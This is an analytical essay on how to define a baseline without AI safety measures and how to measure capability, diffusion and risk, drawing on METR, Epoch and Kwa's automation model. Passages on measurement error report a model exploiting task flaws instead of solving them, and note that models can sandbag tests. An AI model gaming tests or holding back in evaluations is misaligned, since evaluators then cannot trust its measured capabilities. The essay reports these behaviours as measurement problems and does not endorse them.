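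Safety researchers did much to develop training on human feedback, and developers use it to teach models to refuse harmful requests. It also made the models far more useful. In a comparison OpenAI published in 2022, human judges preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A baseline that leaves out human feedback would therefore remove much of the product's value along with a safety measure.

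Usable chatbots would probably have arrived even without training on people's comparisons of answers, but nobody can say how much later or how good they would have been. In 2021 Google researchers had already got a model to follow instructions by training it on written examples instead, and companies had a strong commercial reason to keep looking for a method that worked. A team that leaves comparison-based training out of its baseline has to invent a substitute technology, and its estimate of what safety work achieved will depend heavily on how good it assumes the substitute would be.

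The overlap has persisted since 2022. Bengio and colleagues find that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, the same stage at which they teach it to refuse requests. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also expects in its work on AI scenarios that the number of users will depend partly on guardrails, because a product whose guardrails fail is hard to ship.

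A team can't find the boundary in company budgets either. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability, and doubts that a regulator could tell the two apart. Its illustrative policy makes companies spend at least 25% of their compute on safety. Its forecast assumes that this work advances capability as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research would, so a fifth of the safety compute is in effect capability compute. The group would make companies publish everything they do with the safety compute, so that nobody has to classify it. A regulator can require this, but a modeller who wants to remove safety research still has to decide how much capability progress to remove with it.

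### Measures that governments take for other reasons

Chip export controls raise the same difficulty for governments. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, mainly to keep them from the Chinese military. The controls may also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities and give American developers enough of a lead to spend time on testing. Some people support them for these safety reasons.

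Removing export controls from the baseline means attributing the effects of defence policy to safety policy, while keeping them means counting any safety benefit they bring as part of the baseline. Climate modellers have a milder version of this problem with fuel taxes, which cut emissions although governments levy them largely for revenue. The ambiguity may grow for AI because governments can also apply export controls to models, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models for almost three weeks.

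Protecting weights, too, serves both safety and commercial purposes. The Centre for Future Generations expects poor security to lead mainly to powerful models leaking to the public and China catching up by stealing them. A company unconcerned about either would still guard its weights, because they were expensive to train and its competitors want them. Only the protection beyond what a purely commercial company would pay for counts as a safety measure, and nobody publishes that figure.

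### What existing AI scenarios leave out

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) takes the narrowest approach. It leaves intervention by the UK government out of all five of its scenarios, so that departments can use them as a "shared baseline" for testing their own policies. The scenarios range from a slowdown in AI progress to a take-off with badly misaligned systems.

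The baseline keeps safety measures taken by anyone other than the British government. In two of the scenarios, the US government uses policy to control leading AI companies, and in another, export controls limit the supply of compute. Safety work by developers also varies between scenarios. This makes sense for a British department, which can change British policy but not American policy. However, in the Augmented Growth scenario, the EU and the Five Eyes countries agree on shared safety standards for the most capable systems. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, so the scenario seems to include a British decision that the method was supposed to exclude.

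The scenarios can't show what safety measures achieve in general, because they differ in too many other ways. Augmented Growth and another scenario, Transformation Economy, both score 3 out of 5 for capability. Augmented Growth scores 5 for security and Transformation Economy scores 4, but their scores for international cooperation also differ, at 5 and 1, and access to frontier AI is much more concentrated in Transformation Economy. The difference in security scores therefore doesn't measure the effect of safety standards, just as the difference between the High and Medium climate scenarios doesn't measure the effect of climate policy.

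Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* raises a different objection, that "there is no business-as-usual scenario" for AI because the capabilities it already has will transform work and culture as people adopt them. This is a good argument against expecting an uneventful future, but it doesn't rule out a baseline, because a modeller can still describe a world that changes enormously without anyone adopting a new safety measure.

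The think tank's method is less suited to measuring the effects of safety measures, which was never its aim. Its researchers chose nine yes-or-no factors, including whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse, whether anyone knows how to align very capable systems, and whether powerful open-weight models exist. They then used their judgement to narrow down the 512 possible combinations. The guardrails factor describes an outcome, since it counts as a "yes" if guardrails are good enough to prevent disasters such as misuse that kills more than a million people. Comparing two combinations that differ only in this factor therefore shows the difference between guardrails that work and guardrails that fail, but a baseline needs to show what happens if developers stop building them.

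The team also dropped the scenario in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It considered this scenario plausible but less relevant to policymakers than one with misuse. However, estimating the harm that safeguards prevent after an open-weight release would require the dropped scenario for comparison.

Models of "pacing", or deliberately slowing frontier development, come closest to having a no-regulation baseline. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares various rules with a full-speed path, on which no regulation applies and a developer divides its compute as usual. This path is a reasonable baseline for regulation, but it still includes safety measures, because the developer spends 5% of its compute on safety research. Without any safety knowledge, the final model on the same path would be almost five times as dangerous. Gan also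 assumes that half of the learning about safety comes from studying deployed models and takes no dedicated compute. Setting the safety budget to zero would therefore remove only the other half.

### A rule for choosing, and a specimen

The baseline should depend on the decision that the estimate is for. It should leave out the safety measures that the decision could change, starting from the date when it could change them, and keep everything else the same. A legislator considering a new testing law needs a baseline that freezes current measures. Someone deciding whether to repeal an existing law needs one that removes only that law. A funder who wants to know whether today's safety work is worth continuing should compare a baseline that freezes current measures with one that adds no new measures after today. A baseline that assumes no safety work ever took place is for historians, who should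 give a range of results for different substitutes for human feedback.

A measure that serves both safety and another purpose stays in the baseline if the developer or government would take it even without caring about harm from AI. Training models to follow instructions, chip controls and ordinary weight security clearly meet this test. Refusing to help with weapons is harder to classify, because a company might do it just to avoid lawsuits. In such cases, the team should choose an assumption about whether the measure belongs in the baseline and also run the version with the opposite assumption.

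Safety researchers could fairly object that whenever a safety idea turns out to be profitable, this test moves it into the baseline and safety work stops getting credit for it. This is right for decisions about the future, since companies will now use the idea whether or not anyone funds more safety work. But it would be unfair to judge past safety work this way, just as using today's solar prices understates what earlier subsidies achieved.

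Applying the rule to the funder's question gives a baseline with no new safety measures after a stated date. Two teams could model the same world if they agreed on the following definition.

| Item | Setting in the baseline |
|---|---|
| Base date | 1 December 2026 |
| Who stops | All governments, and every developer in any country that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Existing models and methods | Models keep the safeguards they had on the base date until their developers retire them; engineers forget nothing |
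| Training new models | Developers still teach models to follow instructions and avoid errors that customers would notice; they stop teaching them to refuse dangerous requests |
| Testing | Developers check that products work, but not whether they are dangerous |
| Release | Developers release each model once it is ready to sell; each company keeps its base-date policy on open weights |
| Weight security | Stays at the base-date standard |
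| Safety research | Stops; developers divide the freed compute between capability research and customers in the existing proportion |
| AI safety laws | Governments stop enforcing those in force and never start those still to come |
| Other laws | Liability, fraud and criminal law stay, as do chip export controls at their base-date settings; governments do not use export controls to hold back models |
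| Accidents | Customers, investors and insurers react to them; governments adopt no new AI rules |

The comparison scenario has the same base date as the baseline and the same settings for weight security, chip controls and other laws. In the comparison scenario, developers keep their current practices on refusals, testing, release and safety research, and governments enforce already adopted AI laws from their official start dates.

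The setting for freed compute changes the result. On Gan's full-speed path, capability research gets 50% of compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. Dividing the freed 5% between capability research and customers in proportion to their existing shares raises capability research to 52.6%, whereas giving it all to capability research raises it to 55%. If this setting is left open, two teams could start with amounts of compute for capability research that differ by more than 4%, and the difference in their results would look like a disagreement about what safety measures do.

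## Choosing measures of capability, diffusion and risk

To compare a baseline with another scenario, researchers need outcomes they can measure in both. Tonnes of CO2 are a convenient measure for climate researchers. A tonne causes the same warming whether it comes from a Polish power station or a Brazilian car, so researchers can add up tonnes across countries and years and use physics to estimate the warming from the total. The IPCC's best estimate is that every extra 1,000 billion tonnes raises the temperature by about 0.45°C. The High scenario emits roughly that many more tonnes than the Medium scenario and ends up 0.4°C warmer, which is close to the IPCC's estimate.

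AI has no such unit. Capability doesn't add up across tasks or models. For example, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't show that a model can do a thousand-hour task. There is also no agreed way to calculate harm from capability. The damage a model does depends on who can use it, what safeguards it has and how well its targets defend themselves.

The best-known chart of AI capability comes from METR, a research non-profit, and some writers have compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of CO2 in the air since 1958. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that METR's chart plots a statistical estimate, whereas the Keeling Curve plots a physical quantity. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to every AI score because one more point does not always mean the same amount of improvement, whereas one more degree Celsius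 always means the same amount of heat.

Capability, diffusion and risk have no common unit, so measuring them separately is safer. Many safety measures affect only one of the three, and a combined score could miss that effect.

### Task length

METR scores an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, a method that Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the AI takes. The suite that METR used until November 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each answer. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29% of tasks without a valid timing, it uses an expert's estimate.

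The AI then attempts each task, normally six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable system has a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side equals zero, so the system's 50% task length is 2 to the power α/β minutes. The table gives estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and, for Claude Opus 4.6, from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

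| Model | Released | 50% task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The ranges widen because the suite has too few hard tasks left (saturation). It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people have completed only five of those under timed conditions. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that results above 16 hours are unreliable. An update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI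 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that on the expanded suite GPT-6 Astra completes tasks of about a work week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months.

Equal jumps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

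The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the tasks their own staff give to AI, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with a METR-style estimate. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the task length of the best models in September at 26.7 hours on the METR scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. The true gap could be much smaller, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from another index, not from a METR test, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But the direction is believable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. The same article says that when METR asked models to design new tests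 of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the same family of statistics as exam boards that compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

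Epoch AI computes the index by finding the values that best fit all the published results. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both, and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. The index therefore saturates less easily than METR's suite. But Nguyen and Fithian note that its points have no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

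Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now top the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave both models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that the recent acceleration appears mainly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. A high score is therefore good evidence of a model's ability at that kind of work, but weaker evidence of its ability at other work.

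METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate how much faster the company's models are now improving. The central estimate is about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how reliable the estimate is.

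### Turning a gap into months

A gap of two index points or three hours of task length means little to a legislator. Months of delay are easier to grasp, and the conversion is short:

delay = log₂(baseline task length ÷ task length with the measure) × doubling time

The Government Office for Science cites a rise in task length from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings in 23 months, one every 3.1 months. If a safety measure had left the best model at 9.6 hours instead of 12, a cut of 20%, the delay would be log₂(12 ÷ 9.6) = 0.32 doublings, or about one month. The delay for the same cut would differ under other reasonable doubling times.

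| Source of the doubling time | Months per doubling | Delay from a 20% cut (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to 12 hours in February 2026 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 hour in February 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| METR's January 2026 trend, models since 2024 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| METR's January 2026 trend, models since 2023 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
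| METR's January 2026 trend, models since 2019 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The estimated doubling time depends a good deal on the start date. GPT-4 could already handle tasks of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, so starting in March 2024 leaves out a year in which the best task length barely changed. Starting in February 2025 avoids both that plateau and the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes, and gives a doubling time of 3.3 months.

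A doubling time of 3.6 months seems the best choice for an estimate made now because it is the newest figure and is based on longer tasks. It also matches the tenfold yearly growth described in *METR time horizons now 10x year*. That post forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure doesn't show one yet.

For an index, the delay is the gap divided by the points gained per year. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter dprkay notes gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between some models in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Such a gap is a delay of about three weeks at the recent rate of 29 points a year, or about six weeks at around half that rate, which was roughly Anthropic's pace before the acceleration.

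Expressing effects in months also deals with part of Lewis's objection. If the baseline reaches a given score on 1 March and the other scenario reaches it on 1 April, the delay is a month however anyone rescales the scores, as long as higher scores still mean more capable systems. But a month's delay just before models can help to design weapons could matter far more than a month's delay in 2023.

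The conversion to months of delay also needs a date if the safety measure slows growth instead of causing a single setback. If the safety measure lengthens the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4, the delay is 1.2 months after one year and 2.4 months after two.

### Errors larger than the effect

A delay of one month is small compared with the error in a single test result. The range for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace.

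Some of this error cancels when researchers compare two results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make every task length 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The delay formula uses only a doubling time and the ratio of two task lengths, so an error that scales both lengths equally cancels.

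The best design is to train two versions of one model, with and without the safety measure, and run both on the same tasks with the same software. Even then, the difference in success rates will be small. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks of a certain length and 80% of tasks a fifth as long. If the safety measure cuts the length of task it completes half the time by 20%, its success rate at the original length falls from 50% to about 45%, and detecting that difference takes a great many runs. The design also works only for measures that change a particular model. If a law slows a company's research, nobody can test the model the company would otherwise have built, so researchers have to compare the real model with a projection, which has its own errors.

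Changing the testing software can change a capability measurement. METR ran GPT-4o on the same tasks with two sets of testing software and measured a time horizon of 9.2 minutes with one and 6.0 minutes with the other, a drop of 35%. A team that changed software between its two measurements could mistake such a drop for the effect of a safety measure.

Cheating causes even larger differences. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tasks instead of solving them as intended. Its task length is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. At the current pace, task length would take more than 16 months to grow from the lowest figure to the highest. METR considers none of the three robust.

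A model can also score below its real capability in a test. It may recognise the test and hold back, which researchers call sandbagging, or the testers may not have time to find the tools and instructions that suit it. METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its own tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before release. If safety training makes a model stop holding back, its measured capability goes up although its real capability hasn't changed. Training it to refuse dangerous requests can lower its measured capability, because a refusal in a cybersecurity test looks like a failure. Developers can avoid this by testing a version without refusal training.

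Leaving out unreleased models biases the trend as well as the latest value. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out, while dprkay finds that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast also fits them well. The choice of fit affects any baseline that extrapolates the trend.

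Release dates can also mislead. If a new rule makes companies test each model for three more months before release, public scores will show a three-month delay even if research inside the companies continues at full speed. Measures of capability should therefore use the date when a developer first had the model, with release dates used only for measures of diffusion.

### How far a capability has spread

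The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier is the most useful measure of diffusion for safety purposes, because developers can't recall a model once they have released its weights. To calculate the lag, researchers take the best open-weight model's score and find the date when any model first reached that score. If the best open-weight model scores 150 in December and a closed model first scored 150 in August, the lag is four months.

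In October 2025 Epoch AI used its index to estimate that open-weight models lagged the frontier by about three months on average. Chinese developers now lead in open-weight models, as the Government Office for Science notes, but their best models were still some months behind the frontier in late 2026. Benchmarks may understate this lag, since developers can train models to do well on well-known tests. Running a large open-weight model also takes expensive hardware, so people who have the weights may not be able to use them widely.

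The lag can shrink without open-weight developers speeding up. A gap of seven index points is a lag of almost six months when the frontier advances 15 points a year, but only three months when it advances 29. Researchers should therefore report both the gap in points and the lag in months.

The cost of a fixed capability shows how many people can afford it. Researchers track this cost through the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen benchmark score. In 2025 Epoch AI found that such prices had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. This wide range makes it hard to convert a change in cost into months. If a safeguard added 20% to the cost of running a model, falling prices would offset the increase in about a month at the slow end of the range and in ten days at the fast end. List prices can also move for commercial reasons, for example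 when a company sells below cost to win customers.

User numbers are the easiest figures to find but probably the least informative about danger. ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users in the middle of 2024 and about four times as many by the end of 2025, according to the Government Office for Science's June 2026 report. That growth shows how far ordinary use has spread, which matters for harms that grow with use, such as fraud or emotional dependence. But 600 million new users of a closed chatbot may add less risk of a biological attack than one leaked model without safeguards. For catastrophic misuse, it is better to estimate how many groups can use a given dangerous capability without a developer being able to stop them.

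### Measuring risk

Incident counts are the most direct evidence of harm, but they depend on three quantities at once:

reported incidents = uses × harm per use × share of incidents reported

If the number of users quadruples, as ChatGPT's did, the count of harmful incidents will quadruple even if each use is as safe as before. Disclosure laws can raise the reported count even when the number of incidents falls. Suppose a law halves the number of harmful incidents and raises the share that companies report from 20% to 50%. The reported count goes up by a quarter, and the law appears to have made things worse. Some incidents also happen where outsiders can't see them. The public knows that a breach hit OpenAI's research infrastructure on 19 July 2026, during a test called ExploitGym, because the company published a report on it. Above all, a count of past incidents contains almost no information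 about catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

Researchers can look for danger before anyone gets hurt by measuring how much AI helps novices, often called uplift. They give people a task that resembles part of a harmful project, let only some of them use AI, and compare how many succeed. Such trials can isolate what the AI contributed, but they cover only part of the chain from intention to harm. Someone who completes the laboratory step still needs a motive and materials, and has to avoid the police. Trials with novices also miss how much a model helps experts, and a result for one model may be out of date by the time it is published.

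For catastrophes, the remaining option is to ask experts for a hazard rate, meaning the chance per month that one happens, given that it has not happened yet. Experts can give estimates for events with no precedent, but nobody can check those estimates against past outcomes. Experts also tend not to state which scenario they have in mind. An expert who gives a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2030 is presumably assuming that companies will keep testing their models and training them to refuse dangerous requests. Using that number as the baseline would hide any effect those measures have. It is better to ask each expert for two estimates, one with the measure and one without, and to report how the ratio between them varies between experts.

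### Measures that change only one outcome

Capability scores alone would make many useful safety measures look worthless. The table shows the direct effects to expect from some common ones.

| Measure | Capability of the best model | Diffusion | Harm at a given capability and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Delayed | Often delayed too | Little change |
| Stronger protection of weights | No change | Slower | No change |
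| Later release of open weights | No change | Slower | Lower if defenders use the time |
| Refusal training for a closed model | No change | No change | Lower |

If a company waits six months longer before releasing a model's weights, the model's task length and index score don't change, so a capability measure shows no effect. But if the open weights would have led to two serious cyberattacks a month, the delay prevents twelve during the wait. It may prevent more afterwards if software companies use the six months to repair the flaws that the model can find. Refusal training on a closed model wouldn't change the open-weight lag or user numbers. Its effect would appear only in a measure of harm, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model still answers.

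Even the right kind of measure can mislead if it depends on two things that can change independently. Suppose closed models would reach some dangerous capability in January and open-weight models would reach it in June, a lag of five months. If a cap on training compute applied only to the leading companies and delayed them until April, open-weight developers elsewhere would still get there in June. The lag would fall to two months, which would look like faster diffusion even though nobody had obtained the open weights any earlier. A baseline should therefore state the date on which the capability becomes available in open-weight form, as well as the lag.

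## Projecting AI growth without further safety measures

The specimen baseline fixes what developers and governments stop doing on 1 December 2026. Turning it into a projection requires an estimate of how fast AI would improve after that date. A useful starting point is an identity in the style of Kaya's, with two factors instead of four:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which METR published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa assumes that compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 5. Effective compute is the product of the two, so it grows by a factor of 13 a year, doubling every 3.2 months. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency contributes 63% of that growth and compute 37%.

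### How fast the two factors grow

Estimates of compute growth differ, even though compute looks like the easier factor to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, nearly twice Kwa's rate. Both figures may be right, because a company can enlarge its biggest training run faster than its total stock of chips by giving that run a larger share. Projected growth also depends on the start date. Bengio and colleagues say in one place that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 and in another that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold, which correspond to three and five years of fivefold annual growth.

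Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary much more. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2 to 6 times a year, taken from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects four estimates made in different ways. The table combines each with Kwa's 2.6-fold growth in compute.

| Estimate of algorithmic efficiency | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Effective compute, after four years |
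|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's assumption | 5× | 13× | 29,000× |
| Range in Bengio and colleagues | 2–6× | 5.2–15.6× | 730–59,000× |
| Falling cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2× | 8.4× | 4,900× |
| Falling training compute for a fixed result, language models | 2.7× | 7.0× | 2,400× |
| Falling training compute for a fixed result, image recognition | 2.5× | 6.6× | 1,800× |
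| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1× | 2.8× | 65× |

The last row comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as training runs get bigger contributed a factor of 2,700, so a developer whose training runs stayed small would have gained only about 2.6-fold over those eleven years.

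If that finding is right, the two factors are closely linked, and a developer who stopped adding compute would also lose most of the later gains in efficiency. A modeller who caps compute but keeps the baseline efficiency trend would therefore underestimate the effect of the cap. The Kaya identity has the same weakness, because its factors also depend on one another.

### Kwa's model, step by step

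Growing effective compute by 13 times every year until the 2030s would assume that research itself never changes. Kwa's model drops that assumption, because AI systems already do some of the research that makes the next systems more efficient. It has two equations. The first gives the yearly increase in software efficiency, S:

increase in S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Research output is the product of the first two terms. Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the tasks quickly enough never to delay the research, and that people spend all their time on the rest. If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice the human labour, hence the division by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute raise output.

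The last term accounts for diminishing returns. Once software is ten times as efficient, the same research output produces a percentage gain half as large as before if β is 0.3, and a tenth as large if β is 1.

The second equation gives the automated share:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−v × (log(C × S) − log E)))

E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and v sets how quickly that share, f, rises from there. The curve flattens as f approaches 100%, which it never reaches. Automated research creates a feedback loop in which a larger f raises research output in the first equation, which raises S, which raises f again.

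| Input | Value or range in Kwa's model |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of research tasks AI could do in January 2026 (f) | 25–50% |
| Slowness of automation (1 ÷ v) | 1.5–4.2, so f rises from 50% to 73% when effective compute grows between 4.5 and 67 times |
| Combined returns to labour and compute (α + ζ) | 0.8–1 |
| Labour's share of those returns | 12–35% |
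| Diminishing returns (β) | 0.3–1 |
| Human researchers (L) | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute (C) | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029; growth then slows from 2 times a year in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058 |

Kwa calls these values "basically educated guesses", based on other models and on asking colleagues. The simulations sample at random from the ranges. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks in the second half of 2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

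Most of the first year's growth in research output comes from compute. With every parameter at the middle of its range, AI starts out able to do 37.5% of research tasks and can do almost 60% by January 2027. This raises research output by only about 10%, because labour has a small exponent. Doubling the number of researchers adds 16%, and 2.6 times the compute adds 93%. Together they multiply research output by nearly 2.5. But software is by then more than four times as efficient and further gains are harder to find, so the growth rate of software efficiency falls from 5 times a year to about 4.3.

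Solving the equations year by year with the same middle values gives 99% automation in January 2033, close to Kwa's median. The table shows how far that date moves when one assumption changes.

| Change | Effect on the date of 99% automation |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns are stronger (β of 0.9 instead of 0.65) | 21 months later |
| AI's share of research tasks stops adding to research output after January 2026 | 9 months later |
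| Software efficiency starts out growing 2.5 times a year instead of 5 | 7 months later |
| Developers have 5.3% more compute for capability | Just under 4 weeks earlier |

The last row shows the direct effect of stopping safety research in the specimen baseline, where developers divide the freed 5% of compute between capability research and customers. The effect is only a matter of weeks, far smaller than those in the other rows. One uncertain exponent can move the projection by almost two years, which makes it hard to estimate how much safety research slows AI down.

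Kwa chose several assumptions to be conservative, meaning that they make automation arrive later. In the model, for instance, AI can never do all research tasks, and there is no separate term for research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. These choices are sensible for a forecaster who wants to avoid alarmism, but if feedback is stronger than the model allows, using it as a baseline will give too low an estimate of what a slowdown achieves.

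### Could the feedback sustain itself?

In Kwa's model, AI speeds up research, but growth still depends heavily on new chips. Tadepalli asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers, and concludes that this would require two changes at the same time. AI would have to take over the remaining human tasks quickly, because those tasks would otherwise limit the pace of progress. The computing power needed to run AI would also have to fall quickly, because a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks.

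Each condition is a ratio that has to exceed one. For running costs, Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff, both in logarithms:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

This barely passes. The ratio for taking over tasks passes comfortably at 3.45, but both have wide error ranges, and both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more useful result is that almost half the uncertainty comes from one input, the growth of efficiency. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

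Tadepalli's model leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could stop the acceleration even if both conditions held. Kwa's first equation includes this compute only as part of total compute.

Experts are also unsure how fast AI will advance. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among generalists with strong forecasting records.

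### What the companies report

The best evidence on feedback should come from inside the companies, but their figures are hard to turn into a value for f. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For the third quarter, the company reported more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Whether or not the two figures count code the same way, it is not credible that engineers became over five times as productive in three months.

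Surveys of staff give smaller numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Claude Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Trials outside the company have found much smaller gains. METR measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times in one study, but thinks these are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an earlier trial described by Bengio and colleagues, AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, even though they believed it was helping.

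In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure the automated share directly. According to Tadepalli, Favaro and Wright sorted the company's research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. They estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Kwa's range for January 2026 is 25–50%, so "led by Claude" must be a much stricter test than "AI can do it". Anthropic published only totals, not the task list or ratings, so nobody outside the company can convert one measure into the other.

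In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). DeepMind's October account fits Kwa's model fairly well, since in the model AI also does a large share of the tasks without much effect on the overall pace. METR's assessment that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before fits it less well. A modeller should probably run the baseline once with weak feedback and once with strong feedback, and show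 both results.

### A model with 33 parameters

Kwa built the short model as a simpler version of AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has 33 parameters and divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches a milestone called Automated Coder, at which a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste. In the third, AI improves itself once human researchers are obsolete.

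The extra detail makes it possible to study what happens after coding is automated, which Kwa's model can't do, but it also adds inputs that nobody can measure. The original version set the date of Automated Coder by extending METR's trend in task length, and one parameter controlled whether each doubling of task length would be easier or harder than the last. According to Kwa, changing that parameter alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a median of mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance after 2085.

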